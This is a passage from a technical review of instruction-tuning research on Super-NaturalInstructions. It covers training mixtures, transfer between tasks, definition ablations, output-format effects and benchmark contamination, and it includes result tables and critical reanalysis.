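| Held-out categories | Nothing from the category | Cause-effect classification, grammar correction, stereotype detection, word analogy |
| Familiar categories | Other tasks from the category | Question answering, summarisation, toxicity detection, reasoning, exam questions |
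| Trained tasks | Other instances of the same task | Question answering, summarisation, dialogue |

Iyer and colleagues also looked for text shared between training and test tasks. For every pair of tasks, a program counted the examples that had a 13-word sequence in common. The researchers inspected by hand the roughly 14,000 pairs in which this affected more than 1% of the test examples. If training on one task would give an unfair advantage on the other, they removed one of the two. They kept pairs that shared only a broad source, such as Wikipedia, and had unrelated answers. This check can find passages shared by differently named datasets, such as MC-TACO and MultiRC, but not tasks that ask for the same thing about different texts.

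Each level uses different tasks, so differences between their scores can't be attributed to novelty alone. Averaged over categories, the model tuned on all the training tasks scored 54 on held-out categories, 37 on new tasks from familiar categories and 44 on trained tasks, without examples in the prompt. Held-out categories were supposed to be the hardest, but they include grammar correction, where copying the input already scores very high, while the familiar categories include reasoning problems on which the model scored 3. The levels are more useful for comparing how changes in training affect scores on the same tasks.

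### Less training on Super-NaturalInstructions

In one such experiment, Iyer and colleagues cut Super-NaturalInstructions' share of the training examples from an unadjusted 71% to 25%. They raised FLAN's share from 5% to 35% and PromptSource's from 18% to 34%.

The score on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from familiar categories fell from 69.3 to 62.2, while the score on held-out categories barely changed, from 52.4 to 53.0. With five examples in the prompt, the score again fell on familiar categories, from 61.4 to 53.5, and barely changed on held-out ones, from 61.8 to 62.5.

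The researchers tried ten mixtures in all, and seven of them had a 25% share, so the result does not depend on one unusual mixture:

| Share of Super-NaturalInstructions | Familiar categories | Held-out categories |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 69.3 | 52.4 |
| 40% | 67.3 | 52.4 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 52.3 |
| 25% (mean of seven mixtures) | 62.9 | 52.1 |

One reading is that training on related tasks helps the model with a new task from a familiar category, while a task from a new category has no related tasks in the training data. If the model had become less used to the collection's instruction format, both columns should have fallen. Iyer and colleagues were surprised by the flat column and suggest that the format is so specific that more training on unrelated categories does not help.

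However, the familiar categories in this table come from only two sources, Civil Comments (toxic language) and RACE (reading comprehension from English exams). FLAN's tasks also showed the opposite pattern. When FLAN's share rose from 5% to 35%, its score on a held-out category rose from 79.2 to 86.8, while its score on a familiar one stayed at about 18. The held-out score comes only from COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and the familiar one only from Newsroom, a summarisation dataset. With so few datasets at each level, the difference between levels could easily be due to the particular datasets used.

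### More tasks and more categories

Iyer and colleagues also tuned the model on random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each set containing the smaller ones, and on all 1,531. The tasks of the third level were always in the training set. These are averages over the categories at each level, worked out from the published results, with no examples in the prompt (0) or five (5):

| Training tasks | Held-out (0) | Held-out (5) | Familiar (0) | Familiar (5) | Trained (0) | Trained (5) |
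|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 61 | 15 | 31 | 44 | 49 |
| 64 | 40 | 65 | 21 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| 256 | 46 | 71 | 27 | 31 | 44 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 53 | 73 | 37 | 44 | 45 | 51 |
| 1,531 | 54 | 71 | 37 | 45 | 44 | 49 |

(The averages with five examples leave out summarisation, so they are not directly comparable with the others.)

Additional tasks made no difference to the tasks the model had already trained on. Unseen tasks improved a lot, as they had for Tk-Instruct, and without examples the gain was about 20 points in both held-out and familiar categories. This is awkward for the idea that unseen tasks depend mainly on their relatives. A larger random set contains more tasks from the familiar categories and still none from the held-out ones, so the familiar categories should have gained much more. (Comparing gains on different tasks is also imperfect, since some tasks have more room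 for improvement.)

Much of the gain seems to come from learning what form an answer should take. On cause-effect classification, the model tuned on 16 tasks scored 17 without examples and 50 with five. The model tuned on all the tasks scored 62 without examples and 60 with five. Adding five examples therefore raised the first model's score by 33 points, compared with a 45-point gain from training on 1,500 more tasks.

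The familiar categories also improved unevenly. With five examples, their average was the same at 16 and 256 training tasks, then rose by 13 points at 1,024. Question answering went from 33 to 60 in that step. A few particularly useful tasks may have entered the training set at that point, but this is hard to tell from only one random sequence of sets.

To test variety separately, Iyer and colleagues ordered the categories by size and trained on the largest 4, 16, 64 or all 93, always including the categories of the trained tasks. Going from 4 to 93 categories raised the average without examples from 52 to 54 on the held-out level and from 33 to 37 on the familiar level. With five examples, both averages fell by about a point. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when variety is very low.

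Scores in some categories changed much more than the averages did. Without examples, grammar correction rose from 66 to 85 as the number of training categories grew, while word analogy fell from 33 to 14. Toxicity detection rose from 36 to 62 without examples, but with five examples it scored 68 after training on four categories and 67 after training on all of them. Here too, the additional training mostly provided what a few examples could have supplied.

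*ArgInstruct* (2025) compared training mixtures for argumentation tasks on Gemma-2-9B, a model within the size range of interest. Tuning on argumentation tasks alone worked best for new instances of those tasks. For unseen argumentation tasks, the best mixture also included machine-generated tasks and general instructions. Training data chosen for its effect on familiar tasks may therefore not be the best choice for new ones.

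### The 1.3-billion-parameter version

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Iyer and colleagues report no such pattern on FLAN's tasks, but they tested this only at 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, sizes at which FLAN's results would not predict harm.

OPT-IML's appendix has a more relevant comparison, which scores the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT on 14 unseen datasets, some from held-out categories, before and after instruction tuning. The prompts were adapted from GPT-3's, which should suit the untuned model. The model's average score without examples in the prompt rose from 54.4 to 56.9, so tuning did no overall harm to a decoder-only model well below the size at which FLAN got worse.

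Almost all of the gain came from two datasets for natural language inference, a category held out of tuning. With no examples in the prompt, CB rose from 42.9 to 67.9 and RTE from 54.2 to 66.8, while the average change on the other 12 datasets was slightly below zero. CB has only 56 test items, so its 25-point gain is 14 more correct answers. With 32 examples in the prompt, this small model averaged 54.3 over all 14 datasets before tuning and 54.0 after.

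### Transfer from similar training examples

The evidence suggests that similar training tasks help a model generalise to an unseen task, but that a large part of the gain comes quickly and does not require them.

He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, tested the effect of similarity by changing the order of the training data. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on up to 20 instances from each of 1,600 tasks and tested it on 225 others. A separate model turned the instruction and answer of each instance into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text. The similarity of a training instance $x$ and a test instance $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

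$$\cos(x, t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\| \, \|t\|}$$

The value is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and lower if they diverge. The researchers scored each training instance by combining its average similarity to all the test instances with its similarity to the closest one. They then trained on the instances from most to least similar, from least to most similar, or in random order.

The model's loss on the test tasks (a measure of how poorly it predicts the reference answers) fell fastest and furthest when it trained on the most similar instances first. Random order was second best, and starting with the least similar instances was worst. In another experiment, one model trained only on dissimilar data while another switched to similar data halfway through. Their losses diverged at about the switch, so similar data also helped late in training.

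The experiment has several limitations. He and colleagues split the tasks at random, so many test tasks probably resembled training tasks closely. For example, one test task was to translate TED talks from Polish to Portuguese, and the training set may well have included other TED translation tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new tasks from familiar categories than about held-out categories. The learning rate also followed a schedule that normally shrinks the updates over time, which would give early examples more influence. The researchers did only a few runs on one model, and measured loss instead of answer quality.

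Another result in the same paper is evidence against similarity as the explanation. When He and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Super-NaturalInstructions with its standard split, scores on the held-out categories rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first 160 training examples. Those examples could have come from at most 160 of the 746 training tasks. The model can hardly have learned many tasks from so few examples. It seems more likely that it learned to give the expected kind of answer, using abilities it already had.

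A better test of relatedness keeps the test task fixed and changes what the model trains on. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, did this with Llama-2-13B and two language-inference tasks. They tuned four models, which trained on:

- the test task itself and tasks from other categories
- a different language-inference task and tasks from other categories
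- tasks from all the other categories, but no language inference
- text-generation tasks only

Scores rose consistently as the training tasks got closer to the test task. The trend was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to having only two test tasks. The trend agrees with the 2021 BART result, where question generation scored far higher when other question-writing tasks were kept in the training set.

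Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that a tuned model's scores correlate with the scores its untuned version gets with examples in the prompt. On tasks outside all the training categories, tuned models could solve only tasks that the untuned models could solve with examples. The researchers conclude that pretraining limits which tasks a tuned model can do. If so, similarity to the training tasks may matter less than whether the model had the necessary ability before tuning.

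### How many different instructions a model needs

The number of instructions is hard to separate from their content in real language tasks. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* with an artificial task. The instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the input is the text to change. For example, the rule "replace *iss* with *art*" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi".

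They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on one million examples and varied only the number of different rules in them. Models that saw fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they had thousands of examples of each. Models that saw 1,000 or more always did. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

The kind of rule also mattered. Models trained only on strings with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on less restricted strings was zero. Adding repeated patterns such as "abcabc" did not help. Adding mirrored patterns as well, such as "abccbaabc", let the models apply less restricted rules, provided they had seen more than 500 rules.

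This looks like an extreme version of the difference between familiar and held-out categories, but the analogy is limited. Every rule in the experiment uses the same find-and-replace procedure, whereas a model that moves from summarisation to word analogy needs a different procedure. We can therefore infer little from the threshold of a few hundred rules about how many language tasks a model needs.

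Zhang, Wang and Charton found a similar benefit in pretrained models. They tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When trained on few different instructions, the model handled only sentences with nothing to replace. In *Only-IF* (2024), their follow-up, Mistral-7B learned to rewrite algebraic expressions with rules such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a + b)(a - b)$. With the training data fixed at 50,000 examples, a greater variety of rules improved its accuracy on new rules.

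The spread of training tasks can matter separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes models that learn linear functions from examples in the prompt, with each function represented by a direction in space. The training directions came from a region around one pole, and the test directions came from the opposite side. The models succeeded only once the training region extended about 120 of the possible 180 degrees from the pole. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the abrupt change with task diversity remained when the training tasks had more structure. These models receive no written instructions, so the results concern learning from examples.

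*DIVE* (2026) reports the same benefit from variety for models that use software tools. In its experiments, increasing the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples of the same kind did not make up for a lack of variety, and it widened the gap on most tests with unfamiliar tasks and tools.

### When a similar task does harm

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, measured how individual kinds of task affect one another. From the same set of neuroscience papers, they generated eight kinds of task, including definitions, critiques of methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. In 751 training runs, they tuned models on different mixtures of these tasks and tested them on a kind the mixture left out. The models were five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Every mixture had 6,000 examples,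 divided equally among its kinds of task.

They described the score on the missing task $T$ after training on a mixture $M$ as

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T} \, z_S$$

where $\mu_T$ is a constant, $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes task $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of including $S$, which can be negative. On the largest Qwen3 model, knowing which tasks were in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in scores on a given missing task. Knowing only how many there were explained 11%.

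In this equation, the number of tasks is the sum of the $z_S$, so the slope of a straight line fitted to scores against the number of tasks is a weighted average of the individual effects. The upward trends for Tk-Instruct and OPT-IML therefore show that additional tasks helped on average, although some may have done harm.

In this experiment, training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every Qwen3 size, compared with training on an average task instead. The effect between two tasks could also depend on which one the model was trained on. On the largest model, training on definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5 points, but training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1 point. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. On multi-hop questions and critiques, choosing the most similar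 training tasks gave results 3 to 16 points worse than choosing by measured effect.

This makes "nearest" a poor guide to which particular tasks will help, though it does not contradict He and colleagues, who showed that similar examples help on average over many tasks. The most useful finding for smaller models is that the pattern of help and harm was much the same from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, so it does not seem to be peculiar to large models.

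Siboni and Rostami started from models already trained to follow instructions, so the missing tasks may not have been new to the models. A program scored the written answers by their similarity to GPT-5-mini's answers, with no human check. The pattern changed considerably on a second set of papers, about cancer immunotherapy, although that test was much smaller.

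## Two tests of whether tuned models use the task definition

A tuned model can do well on a held-out category without using most of the definition. The sample answers in its input may be enough to show what the task is, and on a classification task, a model given the permitted labels can guess among them. BART's large gain on classification in 2021 came almost entirely from the definition, but Mishra and colleagues did not test whether a list of labels alone would have worked as well. In 2023, two groups edited the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions and retrained models on the edited versions to find out which parts matter.

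### Definitions cut down to a list of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained T5-large models (770 million parameters) on the benchmark's training tasks and tested them on its 119 English test tasks, all from categories not used in training. They gave some models the original definitions and others a simplified version, in both training and testing. Every input also included two positive examples.

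For classification tasks, the simplified definition keeps only the labels. In one task, the model reads a short story with two possible middles and must choose the one that makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." Generation tasks have no fixed labels, so their simplified definition is empty.

The two kinds of model scored almost the same on both classification and generation, whether they trained on 10 instances per task or 800. Kung and Peng repeated the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter T0 and its own training data. The overall score was 61.93 with the original prompts and 60.69 with the simplified ones.

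The original definitions had a small advantage on classification when Kung and Peng used ROUGE-L instead of exact match, but part of it came from one task where ROUGE-L was misleading. The model must identify what a marked number in a text refers to, and 94% of the correct answers combine the label "REFERENCE" with other words. Neither model got any of these answers exactly right, but the model with the full definition, which contains the word "reference" eight times, gave that label in 55% of its answers, compared with 4% for the other model. This alone raised the first model's ROUGE-L on the task by 33.8 points.

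Kung and Peng also trained a model with wrong examples, replacing the positive example in each training input with a negative one, which has the right form but an incorrect output. They then tested the model with correct examples. The replacement made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task, but with 200, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples at test time lowered the scores of all the models. Most of the worst-affected tasks were word analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". So the models used the examples they were given at test time, even if their training examples had been wrong.

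Two correct examples often reveal the task, so the experiment with simplified definitions measures what the rest of the definition adds to the labels and examples. A model given only a definition might still use it. Wang and colleagues had already found that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 24 points higher with a definition alone than with only the task's name.

### Guessing among valid labels

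To find out where the gains from tuning came from, Kung and Peng compared T5-large with a program that picks a valid label at random. These are the results on the classification tasks:

| System | Answers that are valid labels | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5-large | 27% | 12.78% |
| Tuned on 1 instance per task | 97% | 43% |
| Tuned on 200 instances per task | – | 52% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |

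Tuning on one instance of each training task raised the exact-match score by 30 points, but only to the level of guessing. Only a valid label can be an exact match, so dividing the exact-match score (second column) by the share of valid answers (first column) gives the accuracy of the valid answers, which was about 47% before tuning and 44% after. This tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to answer with a label, but not to choose labels more accurately.

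With 200 instances per task, the model scored about 9 points above guessing, which is only a sixth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

The same problem affected the comparison between T0 and Tk-Instruct, whose largest versions had scored 32.3 and 62.0 on the benchmark. Kung and Peng rescored T0 and a small Tk-Instruct with constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only text that matches one of the valid labels:

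| System | Valid labels | Exact match, unrestricted | Exact match, restricted | ROUGE-L on generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03 | 51.31 | 27.36 |
| Tk-Instruct, 770 million parameters | 96.23% | 44.29 | 47.12 | 42.16 |

T0 went from below chance to above Tk-Instruct, so its low classification score was largely due to the form of its answers. But the comparison is unfair to Tk-Instruct, because this version was trained on only 10 instances per task, and T0's overall ROUGE-L of 32.28 indicates that it was the 11-billion-parameter model, about 14 times larger. T5-large trained on 200 instances per task reached 52% without any restriction. T0 also remained far behind on generation, where a list of labels cannot help.

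Kung and Peng then tested two models with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B is a pretrained model from Meta, and Alpaca is a version of it tuned on 52,000 machine-written instructions and responses. Each input included one example as well as the definition:

| Model | Classification, original definition | Classification, simplified | Generation, original definition | Generation, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
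| LLaMA-7B, trained on the benchmark | 59.19 | 56.61 | 48.80 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, trained on the benchmark | 59.33 | 56.17 | 48.69 | 45.69 |
| Alpaca, no training on the benchmark | 45.08 | 41.66 | 44.40 | 34.80 |

Untuned LLaMA-7B scored 4.40 on classification and 14.31 on generation. Training with simplified definitions produced most of the improvement, and the original definitions added about 3 points. Kung and Peng call this difference minimal, but it is larger than the one they found for T5-large.

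Removing the definition only at test time lowered Alpaca's generation score by almost 10 points. Evidently it had been using the definitions, although its general instruction data did not include the benchmark's training tasks. On classification, it did little better than guessing even with the original definitions.

### Eight kinds of content in a definition

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, took definitions apart in more detail. Three of the researchers labelled the text of all 876 English definitions by what it describes. Their eight categories are:

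- the input
- additional details about the input
- the action to perform
- mentions of the input within the description of the action
- the output
- additional details about the output
- the list of labels
- the meanings of the labels

For example, "You are expected to output 'Text one' if the first sentence is simpler" explains what a label means. The researchers then removed one or more kinds of content from every definition, retrained the models, and tested them on definitions with the same kinds of content removed. They kept the two positive examples in every input.

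Yin and colleagues tested these models on 76 tasks set aside from the benchmark's training tasks, not on the official test set. The 76 tasks cover 11 categories, including text categorisation, dialogue generation and fact verification. They appear to have held out whole categories, because the number of held-out tasks in each of the 11 matches the number of English training tasks listed by Isonuma, Mori and Sakata (2023) in *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization*. However, Yin and colleagues do not mention removing other training tasks built from the same source datasets, so their test may be easier than the official one.

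The next table gives ROUGE-L with and without the whole definition. The baseline copies the input on generation tasks and picks a random label on classification tasks.

| Model | Copying or guessing | No definition | Full definition | Value of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large (400 million) | 39.22 | 38.63 | 40.17 | 1.5 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 39.22 | 43.56 | 47.55 | 4.0 |
| T5-XL (3 billion) | 39.22 | 44.26 | 53.63 | 9.4 |

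The definition helped larger models much more than smaller ones. Part of the difference between BART-Large and T5-Large may come from their different pretraining, so the two T5 models give a better comparison of size. T5-XL led T5-Large by 6 points with definitions but by only 0.7 without them, so almost all of its advantage on these tasks depended on having the definition.

BART-Large barely beat the baseline. On classification it scored 48.9 with full definitions, below the 53.4 that random guessing would achieve.

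The following table shows how many points each model lost on classification when Yin and colleagues removed different parts. A negative number means the score rose.

| Content removed | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 4.7 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Meanings of the labels | 1.9 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Both | 6.1 | 5.1 | 15.5 |
| All descriptions of the input | 0.1 | −4.5 | 5.9 |
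| All additional details | 1.0 | −1.8 | 4.1 |
| Whole definition | 3.2 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Removing the label information lowered scores about as much as removing the entire definition. Removing only the list of labels lowered scores by almost 16 points on tasks whose labels the model had not seen in training, but had no effect on tasks with familiar labels. Removing the meanings of the labels lowered scores by 13 points on tasks with familiar labels and by 6 on tasks with new ones.

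Yin and colleagues suggest that a model needs the labels' meanings because the same label can stand for different things in different tasks. In one task "yes" might mean that a review is positive, and in another that a claim is true. However, a sentence that explains a label usually names it too, so removing the explanation can also remove the only mention of the label.

The other rows avoid this problem. T5-XL lost 4 to 6 points on classification when its definitions lacked the additional details or the input descriptions. In a separate experiment, shuffling the words of each definition lowered its overall score from 53.6 to 48.6, about halfway to its score with no definition. T5-XL thus used more than the label names. T5-Large did better without the input descriptions, which fits Kung and Peng's finding that a model of this size makes little use of anything but the labels.

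A model can use more than the labels without being given a full written definition. Yin and colleagues replaced each definition with a short record of the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels. T5-XL scored almost the same with these records (53.2) as with the definitions, and it did better on classification (73.4 against 70.8).

The researchers also wrote a program that deletes phrases from a definition as long as the model does no worse on 100 labelled instances of the task. On other instances, T5-XL's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1 with only 41% of the text left. The program kept 80% of the label meanings but only about a third of the input descriptions, and it sometimes deleted the main verb describing what to do. The program used labelled data from the test task, so some of the improvement comes from fitting the definition to the model and the task.

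### How much of the gain is output format?

Kung and Peng conclude that the gains from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns, such as the form of the answer. Their evidence is strong for classification with T5-large, where one instance per task produced most of the gain and left the model no better than a guesser.

An experiment with GPT-3 fits this account. *Self-Instruct* (2022), which describes a method for generating instruction data with a language model, reports that untuned GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the 119 test tasks when given only the definitions. It had scored 45.0 when Wang and colleagues also gave it two examples. The examples may have helped mainly by showing what an answer should look like. *Self-Instruct* also attributes some of the advantage of training on the benchmark's own tasks to the similar style and format of the training and test instructions, even for models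 that give the right kind of answer.

The argument is weaker for generation tasks, which have no list of valid answers to guess from. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, copying the input scored 28.9 on generation, while T5-Large scored 36.5 without a definition and 38.3 with one. The model had learned to do more than copy, but it could have taken most of what it needed from the two examples. Adding the definition raised the generation score by 5 points for T5-XL and 3 points for LLaMA-7B, modest gains that cannot come from knowing the labels.

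The test is harder without examples. Lou and Yin (2023), in *Toward Zero-Shot Instruction Following*, trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on definitions alone and tested it on the official test tasks. It scored 28.56 on classification by exact match, well below the 42.6 that Kung and Peng found for random guessing. This small model often failed to use even the list of labels. In one case, it answered "March" when the definition allowed only "yes" or "no". GPT-4 scored 64.51 under the same conditions, so the definitions contain enough information for a more capable model to do much better than random guessing.

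These results suggest that what models learn from tuning depends on their size. Models with a few hundred million parameters mostly learn the form of the answer. From about 3 billion parameters, models also make some use of the content of the definition, though less than the definition's length would suggest.

A tuned model can also have abilities that it did not learn in tuning. If it already learned to understand instructions in pretraining, it might only need to learn from tuning how to respond in the right form. Kung and Peng acknowledge that they did not study this possibility, but later experiments support it.

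An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on responses without the instructions that had prompted them. The models learned what answers look like, but not how they relate to requests. They could still follow a wide range of new instructions, such as planning a trip. Human judges accepted 84% of the responses from the 2-billion-parameter model and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training datasets. Before this training, the models rarely gave a valid response.

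Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, also found that models trained on responses alone followed instructions. Models they trained on instructions and responses from a narrow domain, such as poetry, followed unrelated instructions too, such as a request for a recipe.

Both results are consistent with Kung and Peng's claim that tuning can work mainly by teaching the form of the output. But they weaken the inference that the tuned model is not following instructions, because it may be following them with an ability it had before tuning.

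Including the instructions in training still made some difference. An and colleagues tested the models on requests with several requirements, such as writing five physics questions and putting at least two keywords in brackets after each. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after normal instruction tuning and 69% after training on responses only. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. Both models are more recent and had far more pretraining than T5, and the instructions are open-ended requests, so the results may not apply to T5-large on held-out categories.

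Format remains a problem in measuring newer models. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They changed only the required answer format, for example from plain text to a field in JSON, a standard data format, and kept the instruction and correct answer the same. This changed an untuned model's accuracy by up to 70 points on one set of science questions.

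Gan and colleagues also trained models on single tasks in one format and tested them in others. In the clearest cases, training on RTE, a language-inference dataset, raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in the training format and hardly at all in the other three. Of the 70 combinations of model, task and format in which training helped by at least 10 points, 20 showed almost no transfer to the other formats. Although these tests used tasks the models had been trained on, they show that a model can have a skill and still score low in an unfamiliar format.

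### Rewriting the instructions

If small models have trouble finding the useful parts of a definition, clearer instructions should help them. Yin and colleagues rewrote every definition as a fixed record with three fields, for the input, the action and the output. They also tried an extra training stage in which the model learned to fill in these fields from two examples of a task. On the official test set, the scores were:

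| Model | Original definition | Three-field record | With the extra training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.70 | 43.76 | 44.89 |
| T5-Large | 47.50 | 50.84 | 51.46 |
| T5-XL | 54.08 | 55.58 | 56.12 |

Both changes helped, and the smaller models gained about 4 points, twice as much as T5-XL. Yin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at extracting the key information from ordinary prose. For BART-Large, rewriting the definition raised the score by more than adding the original definition had on the 76 validation tasks. The two gains were measured on different tasks, but they suggest that small models can use some of the information in a definition if it is easier to find.

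In *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the instructions longer instead. They had ChatGPT write about six steps for each training task and five for each test task, then added these to the original definition and examples. In a language-inference task with the answers E, C and N, the original definition explained the letters only indirectly, with the word "respectively", while the added steps specified when to choose each one.

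After further training with the steps, the T5 models improved by 1.0 point at 220 million parameters, 1.7 at 770 million, 1.9 at 3 billion and 0.9 at 11 billion. The extra training alone could have caused some of this, but Wu and colleagues also gave the 3-billion-parameter model the same further training with the steps shuffled, and it scored 54.4, the same as before. The gain therefore depended on the steps being in a sensible order, which is further evidence that a model of this size can use the content of its instructions.

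Providing the steps only in training produced most of the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.0 with the steps only in training and 56.3 with them in both training and testing. Clearer instructions may thus help a model learn the training tasks in a way that carries over to new ones, even if the new tasks have ordinary definitions.

Lou and Yin tried to make T5-base pay more attention to the existing text. Their method picks out up to two important sentences in a definition and repeats them at the end. It then trains the model to give the correct output a higher probability with this highlighted version, $I^+$, than with a less informative one, $I^-$, such as the definition without those sentences. For an input $x$ and correct output $y$, the added loss is

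$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\ \alpha - f_{I^+}(y \mid x) + f_{I^-}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the average probability of the words in the correct output, and $\alpha$ is the margin by which $f$ should be higher for the highlighted version. The loss is zero once the difference reaches that margin. The overall score rose from 33.6 to 36.7, with gains of 4.2 points on generation and 2.0 on classification. Exact match on classification reached only 30.6, still below the score expected from guessing. Some errors came from negation. For example, when told to find a shared word that was not a common one like "the", the model answered "the".

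A higher score does not always mean better understanding. During training, Isonuma and colleagues added vectors to the definitions and adjusted them to improve performance on other tasks. The vectors took the place of words but had no readable meaning. With only a definition at test time, T5-base's score rose from 33.8 to 35.0, about the same gain as from step-by-step instructions. The researchers suggest that the vectors helped by making the training instructions more varied.

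### The Task-Specificity Score

A model has little reason to learn from a definition if it can predict the training answers without it. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measured how much the instruction matters for each training instance. For an instruction $I$, input $x$ and output $y$, they had a language model write $K = 4$ other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input. The score compares the probability of the output under the real instruction with its average probability under the alternatives:

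$$\text{TSS}(I, x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid I, x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid I_k, x)}$$

Suppose a model gives the question "How long did Jack play basketball?" a probability of 0.02 under the event-duration instruction and an average of 0.0002 under the alternatives. The ratio is 100, so the score is about 4.6. If the output is instead "yes", with a probability of 0.5 under the real instruction and an average of 0.25 under the alternatives, the score is only 0.7. A second version, TSS++, compares the real instruction with the alternatives that fit the output best, and gives higher scores to outputs that are more probable under the model.

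Kadasi and colleagues used the scores to choose or weight training data for three models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. One of their three datasets consisted of 20 task types from Natural Instructions. They compared their methods with random selection and two existing filters, adding up the results on four multiple-choice benchmarks. A version of the specificity score did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset with 5% of the data, and in five with 15%.

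The improvements were small. At 5%, the best method beat random selection by an average of 0.7 points on the sum of the four benchmarks, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. This average also favours the new methods, because the best method is chosen from a set that includes random selection, so the difference can never be negative. The largest gain was 6 points in total, which TSS++ achieved over random selection for Llama-3.2-1B with 45% of the Alpaca data.

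In two of the three models tuned on Natural Instructions data, using fewer instances mattered more than choosing them by specificity. Tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the full selection lowered its total benchmark score from 154.2 to 151.6. A random 5% of the data gave 154.4, and the best specificity method gave 155.2. For Llama-3.2-1B, a random 15% gave the best result. The benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning rather than unseen Natural Instructions categories, so it remains unknown whether training on high-scoring instances would make a small model use new definitions more.

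## Whether the test tasks are still unseen by models trained after 2022

The official split of Super-NaturalInstructions lists tasks to leave out of instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues could enforce it because they chose their own training tasks, but they did not control T5's pretraining data. Anyone who later uses the benchmark for another purpose does not have to follow the split.

Test-task contamination was a fairly small problem in 2022. T5's pretraining text dates from 2019, so it cannot include the benchmark's task definitions, although several of the source datasets were already public. The pretraining data of models trained after 2022 may include the benchmark itself.

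### How the benchmark became training data

The benchmark's tasks are in a public GitHub repository, in files that contain the definition, the sample answers and an average of about 3,100 instances with their correct outputs. A developer who collects pretraining text from GitHub can accidentally include the test tasks and their answers.

Other developers deliberately trained on the test tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the Flan 2022 collection contains 1,556 of the benchmark's tasks. Even if all of the roughly 60 missing tasks were official test tasks, the collection would still include more than 90 of the 154 test tasks and about half of the 119 English ones, and it probably includes more.

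Flan-T5 therefore trained on many of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used to test Tk-Instruct. This did not affect the main held-out tests of Longpre and colleagues, which were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks. But a Flan-T5 score on the official test set would not measure performance on held-out categories.

The test tasks can spread further through samples of Flan 2022. *JsonTuning* (2023), which presents a method for tuning models on structured text, describes training on a random sample of Flan 2022 in its original proportions. Such a sample will include official test tasks unless someone removes them first.

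By late 2023 some developers were also adding instruction data to pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as examples. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark scores. For such models, comparing the "untuned" and "tuned" versions no longer isolates the effect of instruction tuning, because the untuned version may already have had some.

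### Leaked answers and familiar tasks

One instance in the cause-effect category of the official test set comes from the COPA dataset. In the first sentence, a woman puts up with a friend's difficult behaviour, and in the second, she knows the friend is having a hard time, so the correct label is "cause".

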